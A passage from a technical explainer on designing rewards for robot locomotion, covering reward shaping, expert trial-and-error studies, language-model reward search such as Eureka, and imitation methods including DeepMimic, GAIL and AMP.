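The terms also depended on one another. Without the bonus, the arm hit buttons from the side instead of pressing them properly. With the bonus and the effort penalty but no distance term, it didn't move. This may have been a failure of exploration, since early random movements would rarely earn the bonus but would always incur the penalty. Selder and colleagues say testing a single reward typically takes 12 to 72 hours with models this detailed, so even a short series of corrections can take weeks.

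A penalty can also suit a trained robot but be too strong for one that has just started learning. *Hold My Beer* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk gently while keeping its hand steady, starts all the penalties at half strength. The training program multiplies their strength by 1.0001, up to full strength, when runs last longer than 2.1 seconds, and by 0.9999 when they last less than 0.4 seconds. This lets the robot learn the task before it has to move smoothly, but the designer has to choose a starting strength, two thresholds and a rate of change as well as the weights.

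### Extra rewards that cancel out

In theory, the weight makes no difference to the best policy if the designer uses potential-based shaping, the safe form of extra reward introduced earlier. Over a run of $T$ steps, the differences in the potential $\Phi$ add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so only the last state's term depends on the policy. That term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer if $\Phi$ is bounded, and in a short run the designer can set the final potential to zero.

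*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a series of subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of reward changes that leave the optimal policies the same.

The mass on the rail shows why potential-based shaping can't remove an ugly optimum. Suppose an engineer tries to slow the mass down with the potential $\Phi = -v^2$, where $v$ is its speed, and ignores discounting. The shaping term subtracts reward as the mass speeds up and returns all of it as the mass brakes. Every trip starts and ends at rest, so the added rewards sum to zero for both the full-force trip and the gentle one. Making the gentle trip score higher requires changing the objective itself, for example with the penalty $\lambda$, and that brings back the problem of choosing a weight.

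Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), tested this kind of shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed. They first tuned a basic reward with two terms for following commands and six general penalties. The robot ran with its legs turned inwards, probably because this made it less likely to topple sideways early in training. The habit persisted, and the robot often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues then added terms for upright posture, body height and leg alignment. They trained ten policies with these terms in ordinary form and ten with them in potential form, and both versions corrected the leg alignment.

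This can fit the theory that potential-based terms do not change the best policy, if the inward-turned legs were only a local optimum. The potential terms may have helped training find a better gait that the basic reward already favoured. The policies trained with these terms did score slightly higher on the basic reward.

The other explanation is that the terms did not cancel exactly. Training was unstable with the usual formula, so Jeon and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 inside the shaping terms while continuing to discount the return by 0.99 per step. Over a long run, the shaping rewards then add up to

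$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last part is an ordinary reward for being in high-potential states, at one hundredth of its normal strength, so the modified terms still pushed the robot slightly towards straight legs.

The two versions differed most clearly in how much the weights mattered. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The policies with potential terms performed about equally well across that range. With ordinary terms, high weights made the robot satisfy the added term at the expense of the basic reward. The posture term did the most harm, because a runner has to lean into turns and its torso naturally sways. Potential terms sped up learning only slightly.

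The potential-based terms were easier to tune partly because they had less influence on the final motion. For a target height of 0.60 metres, the robot's average height was 0.596 metres with the ordinary term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based one. A weak influence is useful if the term is only meant to help training, but it is a drawback if the designer wants the robot to run at that height.

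### Trial and error by experts

Most engineers choose terms and weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% reported trial and error. They cite a review of research on autonomous driving that found trial-and-error reward design in every publication it covered.

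They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for a very simple task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Eighteen were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, and the others were master's students and advanced undergraduates. The first twelve participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the rest a four-by-four one.

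The easy answer was to give 1 point for each step on which the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants added shaping. In the end, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that its best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

One participant's reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
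|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed. An agent that keeps drinking at the water earns 0.3 on every step, but if it walks to the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose points. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. This is the same kind of mistake as the survival bonus that taught a two-legged walker to stand still. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned by ranking states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time.

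They also checked whether participants had *overfitted* their rewards, tuning them so closely to one algorithm or its settings that they worked less well with others. They limited this check to 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried and rejected a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

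This is fairly weak evidence of overfitting. A rejected reward counted as better if it produced as few as about four more steps without hunger out of 200, averaged over training. The researchers also did not test the rewards with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so some participants may simply have made a poor choice. Still, some of the differences were large. With one standard algorithm, one participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for an average of 28 steps per run, compared with about 0.2 for the final reward.

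Stronger evidence comes from a computer experiment in which Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with different settings of a single algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how well the agent did over the whole of training, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. For this task, how well a reward worked with one setting barely predicted how well it would work with another. This is also a problem for automated reward search, which usually chooses a reward before optimising other parts of the training.

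It is unclear how far these results apply to robots. An engineer may spend months on a robot and can watch it move, whereas the participants had an hour. But the participants' reward had only four numbers and no conflict between speed, effort and appearance. An engineer who tunes a dozen weights for one algorithm may have to tune them again after changing the algorithm.

### Shorter rewards and faster simulators

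Hand-written rewards also have advantages. An engineer can read each term, see which fault it addresses and change it without collecting new data. When Digit stomped, van Marum and colleagues knew which quantity to penalise next. Terms can also be reused. Rudin and colleagues used one reward for flat ground, slopes, stairs and obstacles, with no terms specific to a particular gait.

Faster training also makes each repair much quicker. Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor, and trained a policy in under four minutes for flat ground and in twenty minutes for rough terrain. They report that earlier four-legged robots needed 12 to 120 hours of training to cross difficult ground.

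*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for this approach. They write that rewards for humanoids often have more than twenty terms, but theirs had fewer than ten. The robot earned points for following the commanded speed and turn, lifting its feet to a suitable height and not falling. It lost points for extreme poses, for feet that crossed or were not parallel, for leaning and for abrupt changes in the commands it issued. Nearly the same reward worked for two humanoids and three training algorithms, and the two faster algorithms took 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Policies trained this way also ran on both real robots. A reward therefore doesn't have to be overfitted to one algorithm, at least when its designers intend it to work with several.

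Seo and colleagues also shaped the robot's motion in ways not on the list of terms. They used the body's left-right symmetry to encourage a symmetrical walk, and ended a run if anything except the feet touched the ground. One command in five was to stand still, so that the robot would not learn to march on the spot constantly. The penalties became stronger during training, as in *Hold My Beer*. Seo and colleagues describe the resulting motion as natural, but their graphs for walking show how well the robots followed the commanded speed, not how natural they looked or how much energy they used.

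Other recent humanoid work still uses separate reward terms for style. *No More Marching* (2025) trains a robot to walk to a nearby position and face a given direction. Its reward has one part for reaching the target, another for a natural gait, and a third for energy, smoothness and protecting the hardware.

Some of the shortest rewards come from work that uses demonstrations, because the recorded motion already specifies most of the style. *BeyondMimic* (2025) trains a humanoid to follow recorded human motion, with as few as three penalties added to the tracking reward. *OmniRetarget* (2025) uses five reward terms in total, without tuning the settings. It attributes many of the extra terms in earlier motion-tracking work, such as those for foot contact times, to errors in the reference motions, and found them unnecessary with cleaner references.

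Fast simulation shortens each attempt, but repairing the reward may take many attempts. Suppose an engineer wants to try three values for each of the thirteen weights in the quadruped's reward. Changing one weight at a time takes 39 runs, or less than three hours at four minutes per run. Trying every combination takes $3^{13}$ runs, about 1.6 million, which would take the same machine twelve years. Changing one weight at a time is reliable only if the best value for each weight doesn't depend on the others, and in Selder and colleagues' arm the best value sometimes did depend on them.

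Someone also has to judge the results, and a faster simulator does little to speed up tests on a real machine. Digit's excess speed did not appear in simulation, and van Marum and colleagues measured its high energy use on the real robot. They could not repeat these measurements on their improved policy because the hardware failed shortly before their deadline.

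## Can language models write a better reward?

Large language models can write a reward as a short computer program, so researchers have tried handing them most of the work of reward patching. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, described the best-known version:

1. A language model, GPT-4, receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 different rewards.
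2. A training program uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy on each one.
3. A fixed test scores every policy on the task, for example by its forward speed.
4. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. It tells the language model the score and how the value of each reward term changed during training.
5. The language model writes 16 revised rewards. It can change a weight, rewrite a formula or add a term.

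The loop runs five times, so one search trains 80 policies. When Ma and colleagues left out the details in step 4 and reported only the scores, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

In results that are now three years old, Eureka's rewards led to higher scores than rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and the average improvement was 52%. The training algorithm's settings were chosen to suit the human-written rewards, so they probably did not favour Eureka.

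These scores measured only whether the robot did the task. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a humanoid was running. The resulting policy had a forward speed of 5.58, compared with 7.53 for the original, but 15 of 20 people who watched a video of each preferred the slower, steadier one. A search that ranked policies by speed would have chosen the faster one, though this comparison used only one pair of videos.

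### What the search optimises

In mathematical terms, the search looks for

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

where $R$ is a candidate reward, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure that turns it into a policy, and $F$ is the score from step 3. The way a policy moves affects which reward wins only if it affects $F$.

Suppose a program uses this loop to choose the effort penalty $\lambda$ for the 1 kg mass on a rail, and $F$ is higher the sooner the mass arrives. With no penalty, the mass arrives after one second at full force, while a penalty large enough to produce a gentle trip makes it last at least 1.22 seconds. The program would therefore set $\lambda$ to zero and undo the engineer's repair. To prevent this, the engineer could subtract a motor-heating term from $F$, but would then have to decide how much heat is worth a second of delay, which is the same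 decision as choosing $\lambda$.

An advantage of moving the decision into $F$ is that $F$ only has to score finished policies, so it can include a person's opinion of a video or a long test on a real robot. These would be too slow for a reward, which has to score every time step of every training run.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

Many variants of Eureka followed, and their results are hard to compare because they used different tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests six methods under matched conditions on up to 21 simulated tasks from four suites:

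| Suite | Tasks in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Meta-World | Ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer |
| Gym MuJoCo | Five simple control tasks, such as hopping and swimming |
| Assistax | Four tasks in which a robot helps a patient, such as feeding |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling with a humanoid |

In all six methods, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards without seeing the *reference reward*, the human-written reward supplied with each task. Most searches trained 40 policies. The methods differed mainly in how they used earlier attempts. Eureka, for example, revised the best reward from each round, while REvolve kept several groups of rewards and combined them. Five methods used the benchmark's own reward or success test during the search. The sixth, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), used a vision-language model,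 which can interpret images as well as text, to judge video of the robot.

REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where the Reward Design Agent beat it. Otherwise, no method consistently outperformed the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine of the easier tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, which may not be the last one
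- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- using task success as the score
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

Most of the more elaborate ideas, including many of the researchers' own, made little or no clear difference. The researchers then added five simple choices to the Reward Design Agent. Without access to the benchmark's scores, the resulting method ranked above all six methods except REvolve. A version that used the benchmark's rewards to rank candidates came first overall.

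More rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly changed the weights. By then, the language model was mostly doing the tedious tuning that a human engineer would otherwise do by hand.

### High scores without walking

Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips of the trained policies. They judged *completion* (whether the robot did the task) and, in most suites, naturalness. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

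On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were 0, the lowest possible. That figure alone is not strong evidence that high scores accompany strange movement, because many of the policies were also bad at the task, and a humanoid that fails to walk is unlikely to look natural.

Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The published examples flail frantically. Training might simply have found odd solutions, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies.

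The reference reward for walking is a product of scores for posture, speed and low effort. None of these requires the robot to face forwards or put one foot in front of the other, so the reward is under-specified. The researchers ran five of the six methods on HumanoidBench, and four of those five used this reward to choose between candidates. The handwritten policies show that a policy can score well without an ordinary walk, but not that an ordinary walk would score lower.

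In Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch earned a high reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this.

Most successful policies did not look this bad. Only 11 (15%) of the 75 clips that were rated for naturalness and scored high on completion had very low naturalness scores. Strange movement may be less common or harder to recognise in a robot arm. The raters were highly confident in all their naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench, but in only 60% of those for Meta-World and 47% of those for Assistax.

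They also agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83), though these figures come from only 17 and 24 clips that both people rated. With only two raters, both authors, the study can't establish how natural most people would find the movements, although few would consider hopping backwards a normal way to walk.

### Adding video to the feedback

The Reward Design Agent tries to correct this problem by including the robot's behaviour in both the score and the feedback. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 first divided a written instruction into smaller steps. It then examined images from three runs of each policy, along with the values of the reward terms, and scored each step as a success, partial success or failure. Lee and colleagues also instructed it to look for unnatural or unintended behaviour. The policy with the highest average score won the round,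 and GPT-5 used its own criticisms to revise the reward.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. An early policy leaned its torso against the box. GPT-5 gave it half marks for placing its hands on the box, and made the reward for pushing depend on both hands:

$$r_{\text{push}}' = r_{\text{push}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

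Here $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ are scores between 0 and 1 for how well each hand is placed behind the box. If either hand is far away, its score is close to 0 and so is the reward for pushing. An average of the two scores would still have given half the reward for pushing with one hand. An engineer might have written a similar hand-placement rule, but the program found the fault and wrote the fix itself.

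Lee and colleagues report that the final policy pushed the package as intended, while policies trained on Eureka's reward and the human-written one threw or kicked it. They tested the methods on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill suite and four humanoid tasks. In the table, *alignment* measures how well a policy followed the written instruction, and *success* is the fraction of runs that reached the goal.

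| Source of reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka but reached the goal less often. The human-written rewards scored well below the others on these tasks, whether we use the figures given here, which come from a chart, or those in the same paper's text, which are 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success.

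A further test suggests that the improvement came mainly from watching the robot. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to a version of Eureka that reused earlier policies, average alignment on the package and charger-plugging tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

However, the alignment scores don't measure how natural the movement looks. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave all the scores, and its prompt asked whether the robot reached the goal and did the right actions in the right order. A robot could shake throughout while pushing the package with both hands and still follow the instruction. The comparison is also a little unfair to the human-written humanoid rewards, because Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions after the benchmark's designers had written those rewards.

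The scale is unclear too. Lee and colleagues say they divided ratings from 1 to 5 by 5, so the lowest possible score should be 0.2, but several of their reported scores are lower. This makes the exact gaps hard to interpret, although it does not explain why one method scored so much higher than another.

### Can a model judge movement?

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) also takes this general approach, using one model to criticise video of a simulated body with muscles and another to revise the reward code. Such systems depend on the first model detecting what is wrong with the movement.

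There are reasons to doubt that a language model can write a better reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 judged whether poor policies had completed the task about as accurately as people did. For good policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some camera angles also hid whether the robot had completed the task, but the model scored those clips anyway.

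Jerky movement may be particularly hard for vision-language models to judge. *PhySA* (2026) reports that four commercial models tended to give higher aesthetic scores to jerkier clips of humanoids, with an average correlation of 0.66. A search that relied on those scores could make the movement jerkier.

Some video judges also receive too few frames to detect shaking. The judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* received 20 frames from each run, and a HumanoidBench run can last 1,000 steps, so about 50 steps could pass between frames. A foot could vibrate several times in that interval and look still in every frame. A formula for jerk or torque would detect the vibration easily, so a video judge is better suited to faults that are hard to express as formulas, such as pushing a box with the wrong part of the body.

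Automated search also takes a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues estimate that a full search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours on a graphics processor. That may still cost less than an engineer's time, but someone has to check that the winning policy moves acceptably.

None of these comparisons includes a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did use recordings of an expert controller in some of its development work on robot-arm tasks, mainly to check whether a proposed reward scored the expert above a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards and was removed. A reward can pass such a check without requiring the policy to move anything like the expert. The paper also tried penalising policies for departing from the expert's behaviour, but dropped the penalty after task success appeared to fall. It did not measure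 whether the movement became more natural.

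## How does a demonstration become a training signal?

*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al., 2026) trained Boston Dynamics' Atlas, an adult-sized humanoid robot, to walk and jog by following motion capture of a person. On the real robot, each foot rolled from heel to toe, the knees almost straightened, and Atlas slowed from a fast jog to a standstill without stomping. The reward had no term for any of these details, and the researchers think they would be extremely hard to get from reward shaping alone. The researchers also partly credit their motor models and penalties on abrupt movement, and their experiments don't show how much each contributed.

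Even a short recording contains a lot of information. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate a 1.26-second walking clip. Each pose of that humanoid takes 34 numbers, so at 30 poses a second the clip holds about 1,300. These numbers specify the posture, the timing of each step, the moments when the feet touch the ground, and how these fit together, such as how far one knee bends while the other foot is landing. A hand-written reward usually scores such things separately, and the engineer then has to decide how to weight them against each other. The person in the recording has already settled on a compromise between speed, effort, balance and comfort, so nobody has to list or weight these.

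A recording captures effort only indirectly. Suppose someone films the 1 kg mass making its gentle trip along the rail. The differences between successive positions give its speed, and the differences between successive speeds give its acceleration, which for a 1 kg mass equals the force in newtons. The force can therefore be worked out for the whole trip, from 3.84 newtons forwards to 3.84 newtons backwards. The forces in a walking body are harder to work out, because the same motion can come from different splits of the load between the legs when both feet are on the ground, and people can tense opposing muscles without moving. A demonstrated movement also suits the body that made it, so one that is easy for a person may overheat a robot's motor.

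### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the policy draws its actions from a bell curve with centre $\mu(o)$ and a fixed width $\sigma$, then for each recorded pair

$$-\log \pi(a_i \mid o_i) = \frac{\|a_i - \mu(o_i)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

and training becomes an ordinary least-squares fit. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) accordingly describes behaviour cloning as regression on pairs of states and actions. For the mass on the rail, the data would be a log of position, speed and force, and the policy would learn which force goes with each position and speed. This needs no simulator and no reward. If the demonstrator's commands were smooth, a good fit will be smooth too.

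The fit measures errors in the action but not their consequences. An error of one newton counts the same whether it is harmless or tips the robot over. Small errors can also accumulate as the robot drifts away from the situations in the recording.

For body motion, the bigger obstacle is that motion capture contains no actions. The recorded joint angles can't simply serve as the target angles that a policy sends to the joints, because the joint controller described earlier produces torque only when the target differs from the actual angle or the joint is moving. A knee that carries weight while still at its target angle would get no torque and fold. With a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, a knee that must hold 50 newton-metres needs a target 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, away from the recorded angle. The right offset depends on the load, which isn't in the recording.

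In the work by Sleiman and colleagues, the command to each joint was the recorded angle plus a correction, and the policy learned only the correction by trial and error. When the policy had to produce the whole target angle instead, it did worse than any other variation the team tried.

### Inferring the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* treats the recording as evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. According to *RAIL* (2017), Abbeel and Ng's 2004 version first estimates the demonstrator's reward, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.

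Suppose the demonstrator moving the mass along the rail loses one point per second and $\lambda$ points per unit of effort, and wants to lose as few points as possible. The best trip then lasts $(36\lambda)^{1/4}$ seconds. If the recorded trip lasts 1.25 seconds, $\lambda$ must be $1.25^4/36$, or about 0.068. An engineer tuning $\lambda$ by hand would have to find a narrow range by trial and error, but one recording gives the value directly.

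Real behaviour involves many unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the features might be the height of the body or the speed of a joint. A policy's expected return is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

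The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the discounted total of each feature. If $\mu_E$ is the same vector for the demonstrator, the difference between their returns has a limit:

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|$$

If the policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's, which is called *feature matching*, the two earn the same return under any weights, including the true, unknown ones. The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by as much as possible, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the gap is small. Methods of this kind take a lot of computation because each round needs its own reinforcement learning run.

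Someone still has to choose the features. If the list includes body height and step length but leaves out the angle of the feet, a policy that walks with its toes turned in can match the demonstration's total for every feature on the list.

Feature matching also doesn't identify the demonstrator's reward, because many rewards fit the same recording. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes all behaviour equally good, but it is useless for training. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping is fairly harmless, because the best policy stays the same. Two rewards cause more trouble when they favour the same behaviour in the recorded situation but different behaviour in a new one.

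Suppose instead that the demonstrator of the 1.25-second trip was working to a deadline, with a reward of one point for being at rest at the mark after 1.25 seconds, minus a small penalty on effort. The gentle trip is also the best one under this reward, because it uses all the time available and so takes the least effort. If the target moves to half a metre, the best trip under the first reward, which penalises every second, takes 0.88 seconds and peaks at 3.84 newtons. Under the deadline reward, the best trip still takes 1.25 seconds and peaks at 1.92 newtons. We can't predict from the original recording which of these trips the demonstrator would make, but we could find out from a second recording at half a metre.

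### Following the recording frame by frame

A tracking reward skips the question of what the demonstrator wanted. It pays the policy for being in the recorded pose at the recorded moment. Peng and colleagues used this one in DeepMimic:

$$r_t^I = 0.65\,r_t^p + 0.1\,r_t^v + 0.15\,r_t^e + 0.1\,r_t^c$$

Each of the four terms equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the squared error grows. The pose term, for example, is

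$$r_t^p = \exp\left[-2\sum_j \|\hat{q}_t^{\,j} \ominus q_t^{\,j}\|^2\right]$$

where $\hat{q}_t^{\,j}$ is now the recorded orientation of joint $j$, $q_t^{\,j}$ is the character's own, and $\ominus$ gives the rotation between them. The other terms have the same form with a different number in place of the 2. The last column of the table follows from these formulas and shows how large a single error has to be to cut a term in half.

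| Term | What it compares | Weight | Scale | Error that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, $r^p$ | Joint orientations | 0.65 | 2 | 34 degrees in one joint |
| Velocity, $r^v$ | Joint speeds | 0.10 | 0.1 | 2.6 radians per second in one joint |
| End effectors, $r^e$ | Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | 13 cm in one hand or foot |
| Centre of mass, $r^c$ | Position of the body's centre of mass | 0.10 | 10 | 26 cm |

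This reward penalises vibration even though it has no term for it. Suppose an ankle shakes ten times a second by 0.05 radians either way. The pose term stays above 0.99. But the ankle's speed is wrong by up to 3.1 radians per second, which cuts the velocity term to about 0.37 at the fastest moments. The velocity term has a small weight, so the total reward falls by only about 0.06 out of a maximum of 1, but the policy gains nothing from shaking to offset the loss.

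The policy also receives the *phase*, a number between 0 and 1 that marks how far through the clip it should be. Without the phase, the policy would have to infer which pose earns the reward at each moment. Researchers can also add a reward for a task, such as walking in a chosen direction or hitting a target.

The recording makes the goal much more specific, but the policy still has to find the right motor commands by trial and error. Learning to imitate a 1.26-second walking clip took 61 million samples, or more than 23 days of simulated practice at 30 samples a second.

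Success also depended on starting each run at a random moment in the recording and ending it when the character fell, as in the earlier backflip example. Peng and colleagues call both rules critical for flips, spins and kicks, which the policy often failed to imitate when runs had a fixed start and a fixed length. One problem with a fixed start is that a policy that can't land yet earns less reward if it jumps than if it stays on the ground, so it learns not to jump. The recording supplies a set of useful starting points, which a hand-written reward does not.

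With both rules in place, the walk reached 98.5% of the maximum reward, the run 95.1%, the backflip 72.9% and the front flip only 48.5%. These figures are hard to compare between skills because a small delay in a fast flip produces large errors in joint angle and speed.

A frame-by-frame reward compares the character with a particular frame, which becomes awkward when there are many clips. Peng and colleagues could score the character against every clip and keep the highest score. Later systems often added a separate planner that chose which clip to follow, so the planner's choices limited how well the character could do the task.

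### Letting a classifier judge the motion

Adversarial imitation does away with choosing a frame. It comes out of inverse reinforcement learning, which *RAIL* writes as a contest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{c}\;\big(\bar{c}(\pi) - \bar{c}(\pi_E)\big) - H(\pi)$$

Here $c$ is a cost (the opposite of a reward), $\bar{c}(\pi)$ is the average cost of what a policy does, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The maximisation picks the cost under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator, and the minimisation changes the learner to reduce that difference. $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, so among policies that match the demonstrator equally well, the minimisation selects the most random.

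In 2016, Ho and Ermon combined the two steps into a single training loop called *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). The cost now comes from a classifier $D$, a neural network that estimates how likely it is that a given state and action came from the demonstrations. In the notation of Peng and colleagues in AMP, training the classifier means solving

$$\min_D \; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]$$

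and the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$. The loop goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to tell this data from the demonstrations.
3. Score the policy's behaviour with the classifier, and use the scores as rewards to improve the policy.
4. Go back to step 1.

Papers differ in whether the classifier learns to give high values to the policy's data or to the demonstrations. In the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the high values go to the policy's data, so the policy has to minimise $\log D$.

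The classifier replaces the feature list in Abbeel and Ng's method. A hand-made list can leave out the angle of the feet, but if the classifier's inputs reveal that angle, the classifier can learn to use it once it helps distinguish the policy's walk from the real one. When the policy corrects its feet, the classifier has to use some other difference. This is a bit like reward patching, except that the program finds and penalises the next fault automatically.

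AMP applies this idea to style. Since motion capture has no actions, the classifier looks at a *transition*, meaning two successive states $s$ and $s'$. Peng and colleagues also replaced the logarithms with squared errors. The classifier in GAIL becomes so confident when the policy is poor that its output barely changes as the policy improves, which makes learning difficult. The AMP classifier instead aims for a score of 1 on recorded transitions and −1 on the policy's:

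$$\min_D \;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]$$

The style reward is then

$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

It is easier to see what this reward favours by working out the ideal classifier. If a transition occurs with frequency $m$ in the recordings and $p$ in the policy's motion, the loss is smallest at

$$D^* = \frac{m-p}{m+p}$$

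which gives the following rewards:

| How often the policy makes the transition | $D^*$ | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes, although it never occurs in the recordings | −1 | 0 |
| Twice as often as in the recordings | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| As often as in the recordings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Half as often as in the recordings | 0.33 | 0.89 |

A policy that moves exactly like the recordings therefore earns 0.75, not 1. The reward for a movement falls when the policy overuses it and rises when the policy neglects it, so ideally the policy learns to make every movement about as often as the recorded dog or person did. Real classifiers only approximate this ideal. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) write in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* that AMP tends to reproduce only part of a large collection of motions.

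Training two networks against each other is also unstable. Peng and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the classifier's output from changing steeply around recorded transitions, because a steep slope there can push the policy past the recorded motion. They found this penalty crucial. They also trained the classifier on both old and new policy data so that it wouldn't fit the latest batch too closely.

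To see how the style reward works with a task reward, take the weights that Escontrela and colleagues used for their dog recordings, 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. Suppose one policy matches the commanded speed perfectly by vibrating its feet, and the classifier gives it a score of −1. Another trots like the dog, with a classifier score of 0, and earns only 0.9 of the task reward:

$$\text{vibrating: } 0.65 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 1 = 0.35$$

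$$\text{trotting: } 0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.9 \approx 0.80$$

Under the speed reward alone, the vibrating policy would have beaten the trotting one by 1 to 0.9. With these weights, accuracy can't make up for motion that the classifier firmly rejects. Even a dog-like policy that ignores the command completely earns 0.49, more than the vibrating policy. The balance between style and task therefore still matters. With the equal weights that Peng and colleagues chose for AMP, the dog-like policy that ignores the command would earn about 0.38 and lose to the vibrating one at 0.5, while the trotting policy would still win with about 0.83.

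### Why AMP departs from the recording

The AMP classifier scores one transition at a time, with no information about when it occurred, so the policy is free to repeat, skip or reorder parts of the recording. A tracking reward does depend on timing, and it scores the same pose highly at one moment and poorly half a second later.

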